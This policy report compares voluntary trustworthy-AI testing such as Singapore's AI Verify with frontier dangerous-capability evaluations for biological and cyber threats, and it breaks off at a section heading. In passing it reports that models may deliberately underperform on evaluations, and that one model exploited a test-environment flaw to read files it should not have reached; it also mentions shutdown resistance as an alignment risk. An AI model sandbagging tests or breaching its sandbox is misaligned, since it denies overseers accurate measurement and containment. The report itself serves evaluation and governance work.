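# Trustworthy AI Testing and Dangerous Capability Evaluations: Can One Governance Framework Hold Both?

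## Two kinds of AI testing and the question between them

Governments support two kinds of testing for artificial intelligence. Trustworthy AI testing checks an AI product against principles such as fairness, transparency and robustness, usually for its intended use. It is mostly voluntary and mostly public. Dangerous capability evaluation asks whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause catastrophic harm, such as making a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack on a power grid. AI developers, specialist evaluators and government institutes carry out these evaluations, often in secret. They test frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

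Both kinds of testing can apply to the same product, and neither can replace the other. Suppose a bank offers customers a chatbot for loan enquiries, built on a language model it rents from a large developer. The bank needs to know whether the chatbot steers some groups of customers towards worse offers and whether it can handle bad spelling. Months earlier, the developer needed to know whether the same model could coach an amateur through growing a pathogen.

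### What testers examine and what they ask

The network that the developer trained is a model, and the chatbot built on it, with its instructions, data, filters and users, is a system. European legislators made this distinction in the recitals of the EU AI Act, which describe models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The distinction matters in practice because laws of this sort give model providers and system providers different duties, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out.

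Trustworthy AI testing mostly examines systems. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a body under the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, paired testing firms with organisations already using generative AI, and had them test the working application, "not the underlying foundation model". The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons to test more than the model: a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service desk, and every connection between a model and an organisation's existing data and software is another place where something can break.

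Researchers on frontier risk have the opposite worry, that a sufficiently dangerous model could do harm even in a setting that looks harmless. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observed that many governance initiatives classify AI by the setting in which people use it, as the draft EU law does with its "high-risk" applications. A homework helper would rank low on most lists of risky applications, even if a student could get weapons advice out of it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tools for judging both the setting and the model, but their paper focuses on the model.

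The questions differ as much as the objects. Much of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI comes from NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is the US government's standards institute. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote at the direction of Congress and published as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), offers organisations in any sector a way to handle AI risks under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. (Newer US government pages may have "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. President Trump ordered the change in September 2026, though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still write AI.)

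Nearly every framework of this kind uses the terms fairness, transparency and robustness, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) has usable definitions of them. Fairness is a concern for equality and equity, which in practice means finding and managing harmful bias and discrimination. Transparency is the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST says all three depend on context. Ideas of fairness vary between cultures and applications, and people have to choose the measures and passing scores case by case. These definitions date from 2023, and NIST is revising the framework after a July 2025 White House plan required it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

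A dangerous capability evaluator asks what the worst harm is that a model could enable. Shevlane and colleagues defined an extreme risk as damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Industry practice has concentrated on fewer. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry body's member developers typically test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for sophisticated cyberattacks and for autonomous AI research.

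Shevlane and colleagues distinguished dangerous capability evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. That tendency does not matter in a capability evaluation. As a rule of thumb, they treated a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims of its own.

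NIST partly covers this in its idea of robustness, which includes unanticipated uses and the expectation that a system in an unexpected setting will keep harm to people low. But people typically run robustness tests because they worry that an AI system will fail at its task, and capability evaluations because they worry that a model will succeed. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left incompetent performance to existing tests of accuracy and robustness.

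A bank is pleased when its chatbot answers 95% of loan questions correctly, but a developer whose model does as well on questions about laboratory work with viruses has a reason to test further. A low score on a dangerous capability test is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to answer or, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, deliberately underperformed. Evaluators therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which means using tools, prompting or further training to bring out the most a model can do.

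### Who tests, and what follows from the result

In trustworthy AI testing, the company that built or bought the system usually tests it. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit, is typical in combining technical tests, which measure how the AI responds to chosen inputs, with process checks, in which an organisation uses documents to answer questions about how it works. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information explained in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that companies would test themselves and could show the resulting reports to business partners. The ministry also said that the toolkit sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a company's AI is safe or free of bias.

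Developers also do most of the testing of frontier models, for a different reason. They know how they built the model and have deeper access to it than outsiders get, so Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for internal evaluation. They also wanted evaluations by outside researchers and independent auditors, but conceded that there were too few auditors. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government complained that nobody outside the leading companies could verify their results. It added that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters because the work requires very sensitive knowledge, a claim with no counterpart in trustworthy AI testing. The sensitivity of that knowledge also explains some of the secrecy, since publishing a detailed test of steps towards a weapon would reveal some of the steps.

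Under a voluntary framework, a company whose system does poorly on a fairness test is free to repair the system, disclose the finding or carry on. Frontier evaluators want their results to have more influence on developers' decisions. Shevlane and colleagues proposed that, when results are worrying enough, developers should delay or pause a training run and restrict or abandon a release. Several large developers have since published policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of capability fixed in advance at which the developer must act. The Frontier Model Forum presents frontier evaluations as the way to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

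In practice the developer still decides whether to release a model, unless legislators have taken that decision away. The UK government announced at the outset that its institute would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. A government evaluator can therefore know a good deal about a model without having any say in its release.

### Where the two traditions came from

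Trustworthy AI testing grew out of ethics documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines from companies, governments and others, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84, and the issuers disagreed about what the principles meant and how to carry them out. Governments agreed on a common set in May 2019, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles that include fairness, transparency and robustness. These principles now have 47 adherents.

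Meanwhile, engineers had begun to measure fairness numerically. IBM released an open-source toolkit in 2018, and *AI Fairness 360* (2018) describes its aim of bringing together measures then scattered over several small software libraries. One such measure, disparate impact, divides the rate of favourable outcomes in one group by the rate in another. If the bank approves 30% of applications from women and 60% of those from men, the ratio is 0.5; a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. Microsoft's researchers began a similar toolkit, Fairlearn. By 2022, there were enough toolkits for *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) to study how practitioners used them. AI Verify, launched in May of that year, combined open-source tests of this sort with process checks under a government's name.

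The frontier tradition is younger. When *Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023, evaluators already measured racial and gender bias, truthfulness and toxicity in models, but very few evaluations addressed harm on an extreme scale. The paper, written by 21 people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, proposed extending "this toolbox" of existing evaluations to cover such harm.

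The first state-backed institute also planned to do both kinds of testing. When the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it planned evaluations of misuse, safeguards and loss of human control, as well as biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* named the United States and Singapore among the institute's partners. The US founded its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST.

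The scope later narrowed in Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which its staff wrote after about a year of work, still listed societal impacts as a priority, but the examples were now manipulation, unsafe advice and criminal misuse, and no longer included bias and discrimination. The staff said they looked for the greatest potential harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others were not already doing. That sounds more like a division of labour than a disagreement over principle. The institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025.

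Government institutes have also tested models together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes a first attempt, led by the US, the UK and Singapore, on one open model. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a later exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Participants included Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

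### Joining the two

Many trustworthy AI frameworks aim to be interoperable, so that work done under one counts under another. The OECD intends its principles to be a foundation for interoperability. Singapore was already working with the US Department of Commerce on interoperable frameworks when it launched AI Verify. The usual tool is a crosswalk, a table that matches items in one framework to items in another.

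So far this has mostly joined countries that do the same kind of testing. The question in the cases that follow is whether frameworks built to be interoperable can also include frontier testing, or whether they make the division between the two communities permanent.

There is a reasonable case that one framework can hold both kinds of testing. Both kinds of testers need clear claims, sound measurements and good records, and a process check could easily include whether a developer has evaluated its model for dangerous capabilities. The case against is that a crosswalk, a table comparing two frameworks, matches only the items they already contain. If neither has an item on weapons or cyberattacks, the table will show no gap, and a company can fully satisfy both frameworks even though nobody has asked what its model could help a malicious user do.

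The answer depends largely on how closely the two kinds of testing are to be joined. This report assesses each case on a scale of four degrees of connection, from the least demanding to the most.

| Degree of joining | What the parties have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Terms and definitions | The EU, the US and the UN use the OECD's definition of an AI system |
| Shared test methods | Ways of running and scoring a test | Government institutes test one open model together |
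| Recognised results | Acceptance of each other's findings without a repeat test | A regulator accepts a foreign laboratory's robustness report (hypothetical) |
| Shared decisions | The same action on the same result | Two governments hold back any model above an agreed capability threshold (hypothetical) |

A connection at one level does not guarantee a connection at the next. The OECD's definition has succeeded as shared vocabulary, but it describes a system, while frontier evaluators mostly test models. Two institutes can use the same test method and still get different scores for the same model if one spends a week on elicitation and the other a day. The AI Security Institute lists the amount of elicitation effort among its open questions because it affects comparisons between models.

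Recognising another country's results requires more trust, because a regulator would have to rely on an evaluation whose details may be secret, in a field that the AI Security Institute considers too young for evaluations to serve as certification. On shared decisions, the institute notes that 27 countries and the EU recognised at a 2024 summit in Seoul that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds for frontier AI. Agreeing on that role does not settle where a threshold should lie or what a government must do when a model crosses it.

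## Singapore's AI Verify: what a voluntary testing toolkit checks

AI Verify consists of a checklist, called the AI Verify Testing Framework, and testing software. A company answers the process checks in the checklist and uses the software to run the technical tests. The original toolkit is for what the Singapore government calls traditional AI, meaning models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as a bank's model for scoring loan applications. Applications built on large language models have had a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, since 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency behind AI Verify, does not require anyone to use either toolkit.

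### From a principle to a report

A bank that puts its loan model through AI Verify starts from 11 principles. Each principle has outcomes the bank should achieve, processes (the practical steps towards each outcome) and the evidence that would show the bank took them. For every process, the bank answers yes, no or not applicable, and it can add an explanation.

One transparency outcome, for example, is that people affected by a system get the information they need about it. For this outcome, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025) includes the process "Inform relevant stakeholders that AI is used in your products and/or services". The bank needs a record of that communication as evidence, such as a copy of the notice on its application form. A yes answer therefore shows that a notice exists, but little about whether applicants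 understood it. The framework has a more demanding check alongside this one, for generative AI only, which involves a suggestion to interview or observe users to find out what they wrongly assume about the system.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page gives the number of checks under each principle. The last column of the table below shows where the full 2025 document marks a check as technical testing, meaning a company answers it with values from a testing tool.

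| Principle | Checks on the current page | Technical testing for |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | – |
| Explainability | 1 | Traditional AI |
| Reproducibility | 10 | – |
| Safety | 17 | Generative AI |
| Security | 14 | – |
| Robustness | 10 | Both |
| Fairness | 6 | Both |
| Data governance | 4 | – |
| Accountability | 14 | – |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | – |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | – |

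These add up to 106 checks and come from the version of 29 May 2025. The toolkit's documentation, including the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, still gives the 2023 total of 85. The figure of six for fairness appears to include only the checks that apply to generative AI. The full document has 11 fairness checks, ten of which would apply to the bank's loan model.

Only five checks in the document are marked as technical testing. Nearly all the others require documents, though some of these record tests that the company ran in its own way.

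The toolkit turns the bank's answers into a report, but the bank designs that report first. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, users lay out the report page by page, and their choices determine which tests and checks they have to complete. Companies that want to follow the framework closely can use ready-made templates.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample, made for an imaginary company with a credit-risk model. Of the 85 checks then in force, the company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. The noes do not make it fail. For each group of them, the report describes the risk the company is running and makes a recommendation. The company gave no reason for its omissions in explainability and data governance, and the report simply records that. The summary page also shows three out of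 three technical tests as successfully run. This means only that the software finished, though a hurried reader could take it for a perfect score.

### What the technical tests measure

For a technical test, the bank loads its saved model file and a set of test data into the toolkit. The software treats the model as a black box, feeding in cases and examining the outputs without looking at the model's inner workings. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide*, the toolkit supports models that choose between two or more categories and models that predict a number. Most of the tests are for data in tables, but one tests the robustness of models that classify images. The toolkit does not cover language models.

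The main explainability test uses Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs, such as income or age, according to how much each contributed. In the sample report, loan amount, income and age head the list of eight inputs, followed by gender and race. The advice under the chart covers how much of this the company should share with its stakeholders, but not the more obvious question of why race affects a lending decision. Two other methods trace how the model's predictions change as one input rises or falls.

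In the robustness test for tabular data, an algorithm alters the test cases to try to change the model's predictions. The toolkit then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered cases. For images, it applies corruptions such as blurring and makes the same comparison. The sample model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, which the report treats as a large drop. The report suggests adding noise to the training data and reconsidering the deployment. The robustness test measures only the drop, even though 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question may be no better than chance.

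The fairness test compares a model's results for different groups, such as men and women. The company first has to decide which results to compare, and that decision can matter more than anything the software does afterwards.

### One loan model, four fairness gaps

In an invented example, a bank's model processes 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants are creditworthy, and the model approves 54 of them and 6 of the other 40. In group B, 40 are creditworthy, and the model approves 30 of them and 5 of the other 60.

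| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 25 points |
| Approved, among the creditworthy | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 points |
| Approved, among the others | 6 of 40 (15%) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) | 6.7 points |
| Creditworthy, among the approved | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 4.3 points |

The AI Verify Foundation's guide to fairness measures includes all four, under the names equal selection parity, true positive rate parity, false positive rate parity and positive predictive value parity. It also includes disparate impact, which here is 35 divided by 60, or about 0.58. The guide's short definitions of the false positive and false negative rates are the wrong way round, so a firm should check them against a textbook.

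The bank cannot close all the gaps by building a better model. Even a perfect model, which approved every creditworthy applicant and nobody else, would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The gap among creditworthy applicants would disappear, but overall approval rates would still differ by 20 points. To approve 60% of both groups, the bank would have to lend to at least 20 people in group B who are not creditworthy. The foundation says more generally that there are more than 20 fairness measures and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

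To help companies choose, the foundation adapted a decision tree with three questions. A company decides whether fairness in its case means equal representation, few wrong predictions or many correct ones. It then decides whose treatment matters most, for example qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who receive one, and states whether the decision depends heavily on the model. In the foundation's example, an employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified candidates and has a person make the final decision, so the tree leads to true positive rate parity. A bank that reasoned the same way would report the gap of 15 points, while one that chose equal representation would report the gap of 25 points.

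The toolkit sets no pass mark for either. In the sample report, the ideal gap is close to zero. If the company considers its gap negligible and acceptable, there is "no recommendation for further action". If it does not accept the gap, the report suggests looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model or correcting the model's outputs.

There is good reason to leave this open, since a single limit for lending, hiring and medical triage would be hard to defend. But it means that two banks with identical models and customers could use different measures and publish different fairness results, both correctly calculated. Readers need to check which measure each bank chose, and preferably why. All the measures except the first also require the bank to know who was creditworthy, and lenders rarely find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

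### Extending the tests to generative AI

Errors are harder to count in a chatbot, which can write almost anything, than in a loan model, which gives one of a few possible answers. The May 2025 update extended the checklist to generative AI, adding checks on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), models that a company has retrained for its own purposes, and tracing the origin of AI-generated content. The checklist now has 17 safety checks, up from nine in 2023. The same day, IMDA published a mapping of the new version to NIST's guidance on generative AI.

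The measurements come from Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares a benchmark to a set of exam questions. Its example of a question testing knowledge of Singapore is a true-or-false statement that nasi lemak is an Indian rice dish with braised chicken. The correct answer is false, because the dish is Malay.

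To run a test, a developer connects the application to Moonshot, selects a bundle of tests and chooses how many prompts to send. Free-form answers are harder to mark than true-or-false ones, so some tests use a second language model as a judge. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge in its example test, which checks for leaks of confidential data. The developer receives an overall grade from A to E.

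IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines on deciding what to test. It covers five risks: false or invented statements, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to override an application's safeguards. The 2025 draft covered four of these. IMDA added bias in decisions after a consultation in which more than 60 companies gave their views.

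A company following the kit first identifies which of the risks apply to its application and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the finished application as a user would use it, and examines individual components where the results are poor. If a bank's chatbot misstates the bank's lending policy, for example, the fault may lie in the step that retrieves the relevant document rather than in the language model. Finally, the company compares its results with its thresholds. For undesirable content and data leaks, the kit also recommends measuring helpfulness, because an application that refuses every request would otherwise score very well.

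The kit describes two kinds of test for bias. Parity testing compares results across groups, as in the loan example. Perturbation testing changes a single attribute, such as an applicant's gender, and checks whether the recommendation changes. IMDA does not recommend a public benchmark for either, because it holds that every use has its own definition of fairness. It recommends ten benchmarks for other risks, but only two were available in Moonshot when it published the kit in January 2026. IMDA was still developing the benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts about Singapore and content that is unacceptable there.

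As with the older toolkit, there is no common pass mark. IMDA holds that no single baseline could suit every application, so each organisation sets its own threshold.

### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot tested and found

Much of the starter kit's practical advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. About half of the organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States. The rules required an outside party to run technical tests on an application that was live or about to go live, and excluded process checks and self-testing.

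The applications most often used a language model to summarise, to answer questions from a collection of documents or to extract data from text. Twelve of the 17 served an organisation's own staff, and in 12 a person checked or used the output before it took effect. Only three used a model to direct an agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself.

The participants' worries matched these uses. Inaccuracy led the list of risks, with 15 applications, ahead of breaches of existing rules and unsafe content with nine each. Unfair bias had five. The tests were correspondingly specific:

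- For a tool that screens job candidates, the measure was disparate impact by sex, by race and by the two combined.
- Changi Airport's chatbot had to show how often it refused questions that it should have answered.
- At Changi General Hospital, testers checked summaries of medical reports against historical data.
- Testers tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property.

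The foundation drew four lessons from this work. Organisations should take time to decide which risks matter in their setting. They should expect to create their own test data, since nobody had a suitable dataset ready and only five of the 17 applications were tested with standard benchmarks. They should test intermediate steps as well as final outputs, which becomes necessary with agents. Because human review alone is too slow to keep up, they should also use language models as judges, but carefully, and calibrate them against human experts. Participants also reported needing human experts at every stage of testing.

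These findings are about how to test applications. The pilot did not establish how good the applications were, because IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results. That probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it also means that nobody can use the pilot to compare products or estimate how often such applications fail. The sandbox that succeeded the pilot in July 2025 is similarly accommodating, as regulators may observe but participants can exclude them.

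### Who benefits, and what a reader has to take on trust

Firms that cannot afford a custom audit can still use AI Verify. The toolkit for traditional AI runs on an ordinary computer with more than four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and its licence lets anyone use, modify and build on it. A bank can run it on its own machines without handing its model or its customers' data to a government agency. Its compliance staff can work through the checklist while its engineers run the tests.

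A business partner can also learn more from an honest report than from a certificate. The sample report has 29 "no" answers, each listed under a named principle, and a partner can ask about any of them. A certificate with a pass mark would hide those answers if the total score were high enough.

The partner still has to trust the company a great deal, because the company supplies the test data, selects the fairness measure, can skip tests and judges for itself whether its documents justify answering yes. External auditors can also use the framework, and Singapore now accredits outside testing firms, but a company can produce a report without either. It can also withhold a report it dislikes.

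The reliance on documents is partly unavoidable. Running a loan model cannot show whether rejected applicants have somewhere to complain. But documents sometimes replace measurements that someone could make. Under human oversight, for instance, a bank can show that the system passes uncertain cases to staff and that it records how often staff overrule the model, but it does not have to measure how many of the model's mistakes staff catch.

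### Extreme risks in the catalogue and in the checklist

IMDA did know about dangerous capability evaluations. In October 2023, five months after Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal, IMDA adopted their list of dangers in the AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023). This survey sorted existing tests of language models into five categories, including extreme risks. IMDA agreed with Shevlane and colleagues that only frontier models needed to be tested for extreme risks.

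The category listed ten dangerous capabilities, but IMDA found existing tests for just five: cyberattack, weapons acquisition, a model's awareness of its own situation, self-replication and persuasion. For the first two, the only entry was OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described the company's own testing but did not provide a test that other organisations could run. IMDA found no tests for dual-use science, the capability closest to concerns about biological weapons, or for any of the five alignment risks, such as a model resisting shutdown.

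The same publication recommended a minimum set of tests for every language model before release, covering bias, factual accuracy, toxic language, robustness and the leaking of training data. The set left out extreme risks such as weapons knowledge, partly because IMDA derived it from AI Verify's 11 principles, which were drawn up for systems such as loan models. IMDA's staff kept seven principles that they considered relevant to developing and testing models, then narrowed these to robustness, fairness and data governance, the three that could be tested in a language model whatever its use. To address extreme risks, IMDA added separately that developers of frontier models should look for dangerous capabilities with the latest available tools.

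The starter kit's recommended benchmarks still include no dangerous capability test. One of the two already in Moonshot, AILuminate from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether an application produces socially harmful or illegal content, and an application can pass by refusing. The other comes from CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of security tests, but the kit uses only the part on prompt injection, which covers attacks on an application, not attacks that a model could help someone carry out. This choice is defensible for the kit's intended users, because a bank that rents a language model has neither the expertise nor the security clearances to find out whether the model could help build a weapon.

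The checklist, however, now mentions these dangers. Under safety, a company's evidence of continuous risk monitoring should include a pre-deployment assessment of possible misuse, such as misuse involving offensive cyber capabilities or CBRN information. Another check lists the same two dangers with intellectual property infringement and child sexual abuse material, as content the company should identify and prevent. Two data governance checks cover CBRN information in training data. Another safety check includes a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable. This resembles the commitments of frontier developers, except that each company decides for itself what is unacceptable.

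This is shared vocabulary, one of the four degrees of joining. Singapore's framework for trustworthy AI testing now includes terms for catastrophic misuse, but the evidence for each of these checks is internal documentation, and none of them comes with a test method.

Real measurements could enter by one route. An accountability check on suppliers includes the model and system cards of third-party models, in which developers commonly report their safety tests. A bank could cite its supplier's card as evidence that someone had assessed the model for misuse, and so rely on a dangerous capability evaluation that it could not have carried out itself. This would be a modest form of recognised results. But AI Verify sets no standard for how hard the developer must have tried to elicit the capability, or for what result would have been too dangerous, so the bank could answer yes to the check whether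 its supplier had offered a one-paragraph assurance or done a month of expert testing.

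## How a dangerous capability evaluation works: biology and cyberattack

A dangerous capability evaluation starts with a description of a threat and ends with a decision about release. In between, evaluators choose tasks that can stand in for the threat, try to elicit the model's best performance, compare it with what people can do, and check the result against a capability threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the US developer Anthropic released in September, covers each of these steps for chemical and biological weapons.

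### From a threat to a set of tasks

A general biology exam would be a poor test of this danger because making a weapon takes a long series of steps, many of them easy to get wrong, and someone who can answer exam questions may still fail at most of them. Anthropic therefore starts by describing who the attacker would be and what help the model would have to provide. It has two such descriptions, which also serve as its capability thresholds.

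| Threshold | Attacker | What the model would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in obtaining and using a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | A working substitute for the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon |

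The attackers in the first row lack ordinary specialist knowledge, so evaluators can test a model on problems like those working virologists solve. The team in the second row lacks rare talent, so evaluators have to test the model for original ideas and good judgement, which are much harder to mark.

Evaluators cannot ask anyone to build a weapon, so every task is a substitute. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used automatically marked virology tasks and a sequence-design challenge that 57 human specialists had already attempted. In red-teaming sessions, it also had experts in chemical and biological defence develop attack scenarios with the model. In another exercise, biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Planning a defence takes some of the same skills as planning an attack, and Anthropic can describe the exercise publicly.

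A model that scores well on a substitute task may still fail at the real one. Anthropic intends to drop one test, in which the model tries to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA manufacturers' safety checks. The company increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically.

### Bringing out the model's best performance

Anthropic ran its red teaming and automated CB-1 tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions. The version tested was also an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic considered representative of the released model.

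Elicitation involves more than removing refusals. The red-teamers' model also had web search, research tools and the ability to reason at length before answering. In the crop exercise, the biologists worked with experts in using language models, because poor prompts would make the model look weaker than it is.

Dangerous capability evaluators turn off the safety filters that a tester of a bank's chatbot leaves on, because an attacker might get around the filters or steal the model. A bank or a foreign regulator therefore cannot repeat the evaluation by buying the product. The developer has to provide a version that is not for sale, and outside evaluators' access to such versions varies.

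### Comparing the model with people

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The human experts who took the test averaged 0.221. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

Experts who worked with the model were less impressed than these scores might suggest. They rated its uplift from 0 to 4, where 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 to the rare insights of a world-leading one. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts gave it 3, but a third gave it 0. An average would mean little with so few raters and so much disagreement.

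The comments are more informative than the ratings. Reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model readily revised its plans when challenged, but people who did not know what to challenge kept the errors in their work. It also tended to produce the same design however it was prompted. Such a model could badly mislead an amateur, while an expert could correct it but would get few new ideas from it.

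The crop exercise gave a less reassuring result. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this because every team used it.

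### Testing for cyberattack

Much of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so evaluators can let the model attempt one in an isolated environment and check automatically whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for the model that followed in November, includes results from two cyber tests. CyScenarioBench uses attack scenarios, and CVE Rediscovery is named after the public catalogue of known software flaws.

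| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | – |

In about ten weeks, Anthropic's most capable cyber model gained almost 15 points on the first test and cut its failure rate on the second from 21.7% to 10.4%. Anthropic notes that each company's CyScenarioBench score, in the last row, comes from its own set of tasks, so the table does not show that Mythos 5.2 is better at cyberattacks than OpenAI's model.

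These scores also leave out defenders. Real security staff may notice an intrusion and shut it down, so a test environment without them makes attacks look easier. On the other hand, a real attacker can bring their own skills and choose the weakest of many targets. The isolation of a test environment can also fail. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

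### A randomised trial in a real laboratory

None of these tests measures uplift directly. That requires a trial in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, but the company may omit such trials for models that do not advance the capability frontier.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited in the Boston area, were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, including YouTube, but only 77 could also use AI models from Anthropic,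 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

The participants had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Together, these tasks modelled much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

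Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, where a ratio above 1 would have favoured AI.

| What the researchers estimated | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks, from a statistical model using all the tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
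| Completing a typical task of this kind, from the same statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first interval runs from a reduction in success of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five laboratory tasks after the trial to produce the other two rows. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps with a typical task. Both intervals still include 1, so AI may have made no difference.

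There were clearer signs that AI helped with individual steps. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant. Participants with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the AI models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

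The result therefore gives some support to the view that exam-style tests exaggerate the danger from novices. It does not show how much a skilled team would gain, or what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why a null result is weak evidence of safety

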